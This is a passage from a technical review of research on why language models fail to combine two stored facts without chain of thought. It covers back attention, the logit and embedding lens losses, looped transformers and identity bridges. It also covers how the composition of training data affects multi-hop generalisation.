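To bring the information back down, Yu and colleagues added a small trainable component called back attention. The model first processes the whole question as usual. Back attention then lets a low layer read the states that higher layers have produced, adds the result to the low layer's input, and runs the forward pass again. Its output is

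$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W^q)(h_t W^k)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)(h_t W^v)\,W^o,$$

where $h_s$ contains the states of the low layer and $h_t$ those of the higher layers. The four $W$ matrices are learned, and $d'$ is a scaling constant. The softmax determines how much each low-layer position takes from each of the higher-layer states. Unlike back-patching, this requires no separate search for every question, but it does require training.

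They added the component at layer 6 of four models and trained only the component's weights. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B improved by similar amounts. For the question about Mozart, the component learned to bring information from layers 27–30 at "mother" down to layer 6 at the last token.

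That is the kind of transfer that is missing according to the timing explanation, and here it comes with a large improvement. However, the improved model has a component trained for the task and the other model had no such training, so some of the improvement may come from learning the form of the questions or which answers are common. A better comparison would give the same training to a component of the same size that can read only its own layer.

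## Is the bridge entity represented in a form the second hop can use?

Even if a model retrieves the bridge entity in time for the second hop, it may represent it in a form the second hop can't use. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce a vector at the top of the network that gives "Hay" a high score. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, the name "Hay" is in the text and enters at the bottom of the network. In a two-hop question, Hay is the output of the first lookup and the input to the second. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a representation suited to the first role is often unsuited to the second.

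A transformer reads tokens through the embedding matrix $W_E$ and scores possible outputs with a separate unembedding matrix $W_U$. A hidden state can score highly for "Hay" under $W_U$ without resembling the vector that the lower layers receive when her name appears in the input. Training on the two single facts never penalises the difference, because no example requires the model to use one vector in place of the other.

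Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model reads "Hay" back through $W_E$. But it also avoids the timing problem, so its success can't show which of the two problems causes the two-hop failures.

### Rewarding the model for finding the bridge

The reward for representing the bridge entity that Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B came in two versions, which correspond to the two roles. Both use the hidden state $h$ after layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge. For "the singer of the song Imagine", that is the last piece of "Imagine". The logit lens loss asks $h$ to predict the bridge entity $e_2$ as an output:

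$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\log \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)\right)_{e_2},$$

where RMSNorm is the model's usual rescaling step before its output. The embedding lens loss asks $h$ to resemble the bridge entity as an input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}} = -\cos\left(W_E e_2,\, h\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers added one of these auxiliary losses to the ordinary training loss, as $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. The best weights they found were $c = 0.01$ for the logit lens and $c = 0.1$ for the embedding lens.

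With either version, what the model learned about the couples in its two-hop training examples did not carry over to new couples. On new couples, the logit lens loss was around 10 (a probability of about one in 22,000 for the right name) and the cosine was around 0.2, both close to chance.

This result is evidence against the idea that a little extra supervision can teach a general first hop, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about form. That hypothesis would be refuted if the model represented Hay in the input form on a new question and still failed to find Showing.

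The losses also reward the model only for having the bridge entity, not for using it. Balesni and colleagues suggest a stronger objective that would make the final answer depend on the bridge representation, but it requires second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training runs on many machines. The target of the embedding lens may also be wrong, because layer 11 doesn't normally receive raw embeddings. When the model answers "In which city was Hay born?", the state at "Hay" passes through ten layers before it reaches layer 11.

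### Four kinds of new question

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch, which let them control which facts it had to combine. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. Every entity has 20 facts, such as ⟨entity 0⟩ ⟨relation 0⟩ ⟨entity 1⟩, for a total of 40,000.

The researchers used 38,000 of these facts to build 273,600 two-hop training examples. These facts have what is called compositional exposure, because the model sees them in chains as well as on their own. The other 2,000 are isolated, and the model sees them only as single facts. The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, and it learned all 40,000. The researchers then tested it on four kinds of two-hop question that it had not seen in training:

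| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 100% |
| Isolated | Exposed | Over 80% |
| Exposed | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model first memorised its two-hop training examples. Late in training, it learned to answer new questions about exposed facts, and later still, questions that began with an isolated fact. It never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact, even after 3.5 million training steps.

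The pattern could explain the contrast between Hay and Python. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace are both isolated facts, and Llama failed to combine them. Kevin's taste in programming languages is also isolated, but the creator of Python may have appeared in pretraining at the end of many indirect descriptions. That would put Kevin's question in the second row of the table. The comparison also predicts that the model should fail to combine a familiar first fact with a newly taught second one, a case the experiment with Kevin did not cover.

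### Where the second lookup goes missing

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues first looked for the bridge entity with the logit lens. By layer 5, the state at the first relation strongly favoured the bridge entity. In the layers above, the state at the second relation began to favour the final answer. They therefore took the state after layer 5 at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge.

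They then used patching to test whether this representation stays the same when a different fact leads to the same entity. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and another person's boss. The researchers would run the question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, but replace the layer-5 representation of Hay with the one the model builds from the fact about the boss. If the model still answers Showing, the two representations are interchangeable for the upper layers. As a control, they replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy dropped. They also swapped in a second-relation state from a question with a different answer, so that the model couldn't read off an answer already formed there.

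Early in training, the replacements mostly failed. States taken from exposed facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new questions about such facts. States taken from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as the model began to answer questions that started with an isolated fact. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of similar small models, also links success on isolated facts to a representation they share with exposed facts.

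So the first hop works even when it uses an isolated fact. It represents Hay in the form that the upper layers usually receive, so the failure must be in how those layers use that representation.

When the model answers a single question about Hay's birthplace, its lower layers process "Hay" and the relation, and they retrieve the birthplace, Showing, by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to identify Hay first, so the upper layers have to retrieve her birthplace, which training on the single fact never trained them to do.

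The researchers checked this account by fitting a linear map from the state at the relation after layer $\ell$ to the state at the same position after the last layer $L$:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

For single facts, one matrix $W$ predicted the final state almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse. The researchers measured the fit on examples they had not used to find $W$. This matters because a linear map can store facts, so a good fit could come from a lookup, but a matrix that had only stored some individual facts should do badly on others.

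In a second, more direct test, the researchers stopped the position of the relation from reading earlier positions, three layers at a time. Blocking this in layers 6 to 8 made little difference to accuracy on single facts, because the model had finished using the name "Hay" by then. On two-hop questions, blocking access to the bridge entity in those layers reduced accuracy almost to zero.

In the ordinary model, the bridge representation after layer 5 has a cosine of −0.003 with the state after layer 1 when the model reads the same entity's name, so the output and input forms are unrelated, as the hypothesis about form predicts. Yet the same model answers every question about two exposed facts, so its upper layers can start a lookup from the output form if they were trained on that particular second fact in that form. The mismatch still prevents the model from using a fact stored only in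 its lower layers.

### Two ways to repair it

If this diagnosis is right, possible remedies are to have the upper layers also learn the isolated facts, or to pass the bridge entity back through the layers that already store them.

Zhang and colleagues tried the first by continuing to train only layers 6 to 8. They collected the layer-5 representations of entities and relations from two-hop examples, fed them into layer 6 in pairs, and trained those layers to produce the answer for each isolated fact. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. The model never saw an isolated fact as part of a chain, but it became substantially better at two-hop questions that ended with one.

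This extra stage took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. The researchers still consider it a drawback, and it would be a serious one for a large model, because someone would have to find the right layer and repeat the process for every fact the model might need for the second hop.

The other remedy is to make the model loop. The upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the output of the first pass goes through the same computation again. Both hops can then use a fact that the model learns from ordinary text. The table gives accuracy on new questions for two designs, each trained on the artificial facts and on sentences about real people from Wikidata.

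| Looped model | Both exposed | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, artificial facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, artificial facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

With the loop, the model goes from almost always failing to answering most questions correctly in every setting. An appendix to the same paper gives lower scores for the looped model, about 80% when only the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are. Depth also matters, since a looped model with four layers reached only about 10% on pairs of isolated facts. According to the paper, training on written intermediate steps had brought accuracy on such pairs close to 100% in earlier work with the same kind of data.

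The loop also made the two representations of the bridge entity more similar. The cosine similarity between the entity's representation after layer 5 and the state after layer 1 when the model processes its name rose from −0.003 to 0.81. Layers 1 and 5 share weights in the looped model, so they can apply the same lookup to both representations only if the two are similar.

To see which part of the loop was responsible, the researchers tried to imitate it without sharing weights. They fed the raw embeddings of all the single facts directly into layer 5, so that the upper half learned to look them up from the input form. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but was only about 4% when both were. When only the first was isolated, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%, perhaps because the extra training interfered with normal training. Training the two halves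 separately on the single facts raised accuracy to 15% when both facts were isolated and 25% when only the first was. Giving both halves the facts therefore helps, but sharing one set of weights between them works much better.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) found a similar limit in plain loops. After one pass, its looped transformer could recall every individual fact but answered only 8.8% of its two-hop training questions. After the second pass it answered all of them, so the second pass combined the facts. The model still got many questions outside the training distribution wrong, and the researchers then tested whether making the bridge state more like an ordinary embedding would help.

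### Does a model have to store each fact twice?

The first remedy in effect gives the model a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, asked whether an ordinary transformer always needs this second copy. A program could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" by storing every relationship once in a function $f$ and computing $f(f(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$. A transformer uses each layer only once, so it may have to learn two functions with the same content, $f_1$ in its lower layers and $f_2$ in its upper ones.

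The researchers looked for the second copy by measuring how much a model of a given size can learn. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with 17 relationships to others chosen at random. Recording one relationship takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. The table shows what each method would have to store, ignoring the people's names, and how many parameters that would take. It assumes two bits per parameter, a limit that Allen-Zhu and Li had found for simple facts.

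| Method | Bits to store | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| One function, used twice | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Two functions with the same facts | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorised separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. Without chain of thought, the amount the models learned best fitted the second method, in which the model stores each fact twice. With chain of thought, the models learned more than they could have if they stored two copies, and approached the amount possible with one. This makes sense if the model looks up both facts in the same place, one after the other.

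The researchers call this support for their hypothesis, not proof. Even on single facts, their models held about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two, and the curves for two-hop questions bent in ways that no simple limit predicts. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained to read information from hidden states) also recovered the bridge entity no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that had only memorised answers.

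Tests on new questions gave clearer results. The researchers removed a chosen element from all two-hop training questions but kept the single facts in the data. They did this with seven kinds of element, such as a first entity, a relation or a particular pair of second entity and attribute. Without chain of thought, the models could answer new questions only if both facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop training questions. A model could know who Bob's mother is and still be unable to use that fact as a first hop. We would expect this if $f_1$ and $f_2$ learn separately.

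This result conflicts with one from Zhang and colleagues, whose model learned to use isolated facts for the first hop. Spare capacity may explain the difference. Their model has about 57 million weights in its layers, by the usual estimate, and its 40,000 facts would need only about a quarter of a million weights. Johnston and colleagues chose models close to their capacity limits, which may have had no room to develop a shared representation. The studies agree that training on the single fact was never enough for the second hop.

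Even with chain of thought, these small models didn't always succeed. They always succeeded when the pair missing from two-hop training was the second entity and its attribute, but never when the first entity was missing, and results in the other cases varied from run to run. A model can therefore store a fact without being able to use it in every position.

### Training a model to map Hay to Hay

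Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the mismatch between output and input more directly. They trained a GPT-2 model on artificial single facts, saved its internal state after it read the equivalent of "Russ, spouse", and inserted that state in place of "Hay" in "Hay, birthplace". If the model treated that state as Hay, it should have answered "Showing", but it failed completely.

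Their remedy, the identity bridge, is an extra training example for each bridge entity in which the model is given "Hay" and must produce "Hay". Models trained on these examples and the single facts, but no two-hop examples, began to answer two-hop questions. In the simplest setting, with one kind of first relation, Llama-, Qwen- and Gemma-style models were nearly perfect.

It would be natural to conclude that the extra examples align the two forms and so allow a proper second lookup. Lin and colleagues argue that something else happens. They analyse a one-layer model with uniform attention, in which every input token adds its own list of scores to the output. Part of that model's table of scores might look like this, with rows for the inputs Russ and Hay and columns for the outputs Hay and Showing:

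$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on the marriage sets the top left entry, training on the birthplace sets the bottom right one, and the identity example sets the bottom left one. No example sets $x$, the score that Russ gives to Showing. But gradient descent tends to favour tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and is low when rows share the same pattern. For this table it is

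$$\|A\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - x|}.$$

The norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so training pushes the model to link Russ to Showing. Without the identity example, the bottom left entry is free as well. Setting both free entries to 0 or both to 1 then gives the same norm, so training no longer favours the link. In the full proof, which covers many couples, the model scores the right city no higher than other cities for Russ, and it gets every two-hop question wrong.

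The model therefore answers correctly without looking up Hay. This shortcut from Russ to Showing is unusual because the two never appeared together in training, so screening documents for co-occurrence would not detect it.

The shortcut explains why the remedy weakens as the task gets harder. If Russ has a spouse, a boss and a best friend, he acquires links to all three of their birthplaces, and a model that only adds up scores can't reliably tell which one the question is about. As the number of first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in every architecture tested, and ordinary GPT-2 declined in step with the one-layer model. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. The remedy therefore worked entity by entity, and the models had not learned a general rule that a name they produce is the same as that name when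 they read it.

Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, or smaller starting weights restored much of the accuracy on harder tasks. With either change, the state after "Russ, spouse" moved closer to the state for "Hay", which suggests something more like a real second lookup. The evidence for this shift is a two-dimensional plot of a few examples, and such plots can distort distances. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity examples are necessary in another simplified model, where they align the representations of Russ and Hay. Without these examples, the two representations remain almost unrelated.

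Lin and colleagues believe that large language models acquire something like identity bridges in pretraining by learning to repeat words. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on single real facts and gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of", with no mention of the author. The probability of the right city rose on these prompts for two-hop questions that the models had newly learned to answer, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong. This fits a direct link from the novel to the city, but a model might also guess that the prompt means the author and make both hops.

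Being able to repeat a name is not enough. Llama 3 can do that easily, and in the experiment with the invented couples, the answer to "In which city was Hay born?" began with "Hay". The model therefore practised reading and then producing the name 30 times for each birthplace, but it still could not connect Russ to Showing. It may have copied the word through attention without changing how it stored either fact. Pretraining doesn't reliably supply the missing connection either. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) pretrained eight-billion-parameter transformers on a trillion tokens, and they scored about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years, where guessing would score 33.3%.

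## What must the training data contain for two facts to combine?

The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained could use a fact in the second hop only if its training text had chained that fact to others. Other groups have trained similar models from scratch on texts they controlled. Their experiments show how many chains a model needs, which facts the chains must include and how they must be worded.

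### How many combinations does each fact need?

Zhang and colleagues took their artificial world from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues trained a similar model on all the single facts and some of the possible two-hop combinations, then tested it on combinations they had left out.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training, accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts kept rising and was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This late generalisation is called grokking. For pairs of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

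How soon the model generalised depended on the ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop training examples}}{\text{exposed single facts}},$$

which was 273,600/38,000 = 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning its training examples. When the researchers added more entities but kept the ratio fixed, the delay stayed about the same. What helped was more combinations per fact, and adding facts and combinations in the same proportion did not.

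Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. It can memorise every combination separately, or it can keep one copy of each single fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers. For $N$ exposed facts, the number of entries is

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = N(1+\phi), \qquad N_{\text{combine}} \le 2N.$$

At a ratio of 7.2, memorising takes 8.2 entries per fact, and combining takes at most two. In the long run, training tends to favour the solution that needs fewer entries, partly because of weight decay. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner.

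A ratio of 18 is extreme, though. In this world, each exposed fact leads to about 19 others, so the training data contained about 95% of the possible combinations and the model only had to infer the rest. At a ratio of 7.2, the data contained about 38%. Ordinary text is unlikely to cover so many combinations of facts about most people.

The same calculation suggests another reason why Llama 3 failed with the invented couples of Balesni and colleagues. Each demonstrated triplet gave the model two single facts and one combination. Memorising all three takes three entries. Combining the facts by a general rule also takes three, because the model must store the marriage once and the birthplace twice, so learning the rule would have saved no storage. Llama also made only one pass through the data, whereas the model that Wang and colleagues trained needed more than a thousand to become nearly perfect,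 judging by the size of its training batches. A pretrained model might need fewer, since it doesn't start from nothing.

### Where does a fact have to appear?

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model in the same artificial world, and isolated facts again worked only as the first hop. The researchers then tested which part of a fact's exposure during training matters for combining it with another fact.

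In one experiment, researchers removed some facts from the second position in every two-hop training question but still allowed them in the first. If one of these facts was that Hay was born in Showing, the model might practise naming the mayor of the city where Hay was born, but it would never practise naming the birthplace of someone's spouse or boss when the spouse or boss was Hay. In the test, the model consistently failed on questions that needed the chosen facts as the second hop, and its other answers were unaffected. Facts that appeared more often in the second position also became usable there earlier in training.

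When Ye and colleagues trained the model only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, it still learned to answer new combinations of the facts in those questions. Adding the single facts made it learn this sooner. Training on a fact by itself is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for using it as a second hop, at least in a model this small.

The first hop is easier because of the order of the tokens. In this dataset, the question about Russ's spouse would be "Russ, spouse" and the two-hop question would be "Russ, spouse, birthplace". The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at "spouse" is the same in both questions. Learning whom Russ married therefore also shapes the state that the two-hop question uses. The fact about Hay's birthplace has no such connection to the two-hop question, because it begins with "Hay", a name the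 question doesn't contain.

In English, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" has words before "Russ" that the question about his marriage lacks, so the two hidden states would be similar at best. The first hop's advantage may therefore be smaller in natural language.

Whether a model can combine facts also depends on what share of the single facts is exposed. When 80% were exposed, the model learned to start from an isolated fact, but at 50% or 30% it did not. Ye and colleagues call even the successful case illusory, because isolated facts work only when their representations move closer to those of exposed facts. That seems too harsh, since the model does answer correctly and patching shows that it uses the bridge entity to do so. But the success is fragile, because the mixture of training data can prevent it.

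A model can still learn to use isolated facts to answer comparison questions. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to say which of two entities had the higher value for some attribute, such as age. After long training, it could compare entities whose values had never appeared in any comparison. The lower layers look up both values at the same time, and the upper layers compare them. The model needs to store each fact only once, because neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

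### What happens with longer chains?

If a model has to train on combinations of facts, longer chains should need many more training examples, because there are far more possible chains. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many more in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relationships each, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training text included every individual fact, in short profiles, and some of the possible questions.

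The people formed five groups of 100, and every relationship led from one group to the next. Questions always began in the first group, so there were 40,000 possible two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The table shows accuracy on new questions. A dash means the researchers ran no test, either because too few questions existed or because a smaller number had been enough.

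| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 million | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2 million | – | – | 100% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three chain lengths, but a smaller world with 250 people showed the same steep growth. Compared with the number of questions they had used for two hops in that world, three hops took five times as many and four hops took at least 20 times as many. The share of all possible questions that the model needed fell as hops were added. Two million questions is only an eighth of the possible four-hop questions, so the model was not simply memorising most of the answers.

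The table also shows that a model can see a fact in the right position during training and still fail to combine it with others. With 20,000 training questions, each fact that can end a chain appears in that position about ten times on average, whether the chains have two hops or four. Yet the model correctly answered almost all of the new two-hop questions and almost none of the new four-hop questions.

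To find the cause, Yao and colleagues limited the first two relationships in the four-hop questions to a single choice each. The model then learned the task from only 20,000 questions, although it still had to combine four facts. As they allowed more relationships, the number of questions it needed rose quickly. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the number of possible sequences of relationships, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four.

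When training began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, the model needed 100,000 four-hop questions to reach perfect accuracy, a twentieth of the previous number. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little, even with the same number of training steps. When the easier questions came first, the early layers learned to find the first bridge entity, and later training could build on that. Three-hop questions still needed twice the original amount of data and four-hop questions five times, so the data requirement still grew with the number of hops, but more slowly.

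This is an effect of question difficulty. It doesn't show whether a model must also learn a fact before it reads text that relies on it. That question would matter more in pretraining, where nobody sorts documents by number of hops.

### Nine ways to write about 100,000 people

Artificial tokens lack most of the variety of natural language, so Karmim and colleagues tested exposure with written biographies, based on those Allen-Zhu and Li invented to study single facts. Each person had five differently worded biographies, which the earlier work had shown to be necessary for reliable recall.

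To make two-hop questions possible, Karmim and colleagues gave each of the 100,000 people one friend and one enemy, in addition to the six facts in the original biographies. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. The training data included ordinary biographies of everyone, but it included text that chained two facts for only one group, the exposed group. No one in the other, held-out group appeared anywhere in a chain.

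The chains were either implicit or explicit. If Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, who was born in Ashford, an implicit chain leaves her out: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." An explicit chain names her: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." The researchers wrote both kinds as sentences and as structured triples labeled by entity, relation and value. After pretraining GPT-2 Small on each mixture, they fine-tuned it on single-hop and two-hop questions covering three-quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the rest and on the held-out group.

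| Text added about exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed | Two-hop accuracy, held out | Single facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Implicit triples | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Explicit triples | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Implicit and explicit triples | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Implicit and explicit sentences | 68% | 1% | 79% |
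| Implicit and explicit, both forms | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No mixture helped the model combine facts about the held-out people. In some rows the model also could no longer recall many of their single facts, probably because biographies made up only 30% of each training batch. But forgetting can't explain the whole failure, because with the best mixture the model still recalled 82% of those facts and combined almost none. A model built like Llama 3 gave nearly the same results, with 78% at best for exposed people and about 1% to 2% for held-out people.

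### Why naming the friend doesn't help

Explicit chains were useless on their own, even though they contain more information than implicit ones. The reason lies in what the model has to predict. When it reads the explicit sentence, the loss for the city is

$$-\log p(\text{Ashford} \mid \text{Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in}).$$

The model can lower this loss by reading the name "Delia Crane" and recalling where she was born, which is an ordinary single fact. In the implicit sentence, the loss is

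$$-\log p(\text{Ashford} \mid \text{Marcus Halloway's friend was born in}).$$

Now no name is available, so the model has to get from Marcus to Ashford internally, as the test also requires. An explicit chain is a short chain of thought, and practising with a visible bridge doesn't teach the model to do without one.

Explicit chains did seem to help when combined with implicit ones. Karmim and colleagues suggest that naming the bridge helps the model represent it the same way in both kinds of text. The evidence is mixed, because adding explicit chains raised accuracy from 54% to 68% for sentences but lowered it from 71% to 69% for triples.

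### Does 76% mean that the model combined the facts?

The score for exposed people may not show composition. An implicit sentence, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", states the answer to a two-hop question, so a model that had read it could answer from memory. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe any step to keep the matching sentences out of pretraining.

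Three further results also suggest that the model was not combining facts. With the best mixture, it answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly, but a breakdown by type of fact shows that it gave the correct friend for only 60% of the exposed test people. (This 60% is hard to reconcile with the 99% that the paper reports for single facts overall.) Among two-hop questions whose single facts the model answered correctly, its success rate was 60%, lower than its overall score. If it were combining the facts, knowing both should have helped. Finally, it correctly answered only about 1% of three-hop questions, whose answers had never appeared in the pretraining text.

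The ratio of two-hop facts to single facts, which Wang and colleagues identified, is low enough here to make memorisation likely. Each person has eight single facts and at most 16 two-hop facts, so the ratio is at most two. Karmim and colleagues describe their mixture as heavily weighted towards composition because chains made up 70% of most batches. But repeating the same chains more often doesn't create new combinations, so it does little to stop the model from memorising them.

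The paper concludes that the model learned associations specific to certain people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Trying to fix this failure by adding composed sentences to the training data may therefore teach a model little beyond the answers those sentences state.

The researchers also conclude that exposure is necessary for composition. But the held-out people's friends were held out too, so both facts in every question about them were isolated. The experiment therefore can't show whether a held-out person could begin a chain that ends with an exposed friend, which is the case where the artificial models succeed. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that holding out half of the people was unfavourable even for such a chain.

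### Can a fact reach second position without being in a chain?

Writing out chains for every fact would be impractical because the number of chains grows much faster than the number of facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* tests a less demanding remedy in a smaller version of the artificial world, with 200 entities and 4,000 facts. The researchers showed the model every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front of it.

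In a two-hop question such as "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the second relation, "birthplace", is the third token. The extra examples, such as "placeholder, Hay, birthplace", start with a placeholder so that "birthplace" is again third. "Hay" is then in the second position, in place of "spouse", where the model normally builds its representation of the bridge entity. The extra examples contain no chains, only facts the model already had.

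With these examples, the model eventually answered every new question about two isolated facts. In the ordinary version of the same experiment, its accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers then removed one part of the remedy at a time:

| Change to the remedy | New questions about isolated facts |
|---|---|
| None | Complete success |
| Placeholder examples only for isolated facts | Failure |
| Placeholder examples for all exposed and some isolated facts | Partial success |
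| No two-hop examples in training | Failure, for exposed facts as well |

The exposed facts seem to link the placeholder format to two-hop chains. The model learns to combine these facts from the two-hop examples, and it also sees them in the placeholder format. The isolated facts share that format and can then take part in the same computation. This changes the conclusion of Ye and colleagues, because a fact doesn't have to appear in a chain itself if other facts connect its format to chains.

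It is unclear how the transfer works inside the model. "Hay" is in the text of the placeholder examples, so the lower layers could look up her birthplace as usual, and nothing obviously forces the upper layers to store it. The experiment measures only accuracy, but blocking attention in the upper layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, could show where the second lookup now happens.

The remedy may also work by correcting a quirk of the dataset. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text. Without the extra examples, the relation in an isolated fact is always the second token, so the model never sees that fact's relation in third place before the test. Ordinary sentences don't restrict a relation to one position. The biographies of Karmim and colleagues presented facts in varied orders, but the model still failed on the held-out people.

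It is also unclear whether the result holds at larger scale. In the full world of 2,000 entities, the model improved on isolated facts but did not reach full accuracy in the available training time, and giving placeholder examples to only some of the isolated facts did not work. The smaller world is also much denser, with a ratio of 12.6, so the model trained on about two-thirds of all possible combinations of exposed facts.

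### Does this explain Python and Hay?

The same pattern may explain why the models Balesni and colleagues tested could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language but never the birthplace of Russ's spouse. During pretraining, the models may already have used the fact about who created Python as a second hop. For example, an article about a company might mention the creator of its main programming language without naming Python. A model that learns to predict the creator's name there has practised the lookup it needs for the question about Kevin.

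The results from the small models support this, because those models could end a chain only with facts that training had already put in second position. A familiar bridge was not enough for them. The facts that Ye and colleagues kept out of second position involved entities that appeared in many other chains, and the model still couldn't use those facts to end a chain. If large models behave the same way, teaching a model that an invented club has adopted Python should not let it name the club that adopted Kevin's favourite language.

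The explanation would also account for partial success. Facts became usable earlier when they appeared more often in second position, so natural facts should differ widely in how well they combine. They do differ, both among the datasets of Balesni and colleagues and between country and year questions. Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute the latter difference to exposure as well.

This evidence is indirect, and natural facts have other advantages, such as more frequent and varied repetition in training. Facts that a model recalls equally well may also differ in how they are represented. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. The paper found that the ease of reading a fact from the model with a linear method before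 fine-tuning predicted such inferences better than recall did, even after controlling for how often the subject appeared. These inferences are statistical guesses rather than two-hop lookups, but they show that recall is a poor guide to what else a model can do with a fact.

The small models also learned under conditions that no large model shares. Their facts were random, so no pattern could help them guess, and all facts of the same kind were about equally common. They trained on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a large model trains on most documents only a few times. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the model's accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact fluctuated widely. They justify their mixture of data by assuming that chains are more common than isolated facts in real text, but they didn't measure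 this. Karmim and colleagues add that related facts in the same long document might have the same effect as a chain, but they couldn't test this because their biographies were short.

A direct test could use the invented couples again. Suppose that Hay is also Tom's boss and Ann's neighbour. Researchers would train one model on sentences such as "Tom's boss was born in Showing", which use her birthplace as a second hop without naming her or mentioning Russ. They would train another on just as many extra sentences that do name her, such as "Hay, Tom's boss, was born in Showing". They would then ask both models where Russ's spouse was born. If only the first answered correctly, the cause would have to be practice in using the birthplace as a second hop, because the birthplace appeared equally often in both models' training data. Researchers would need to give Hay and many other people several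 such connections each, or the model might just memorise a separate answer for each connection.

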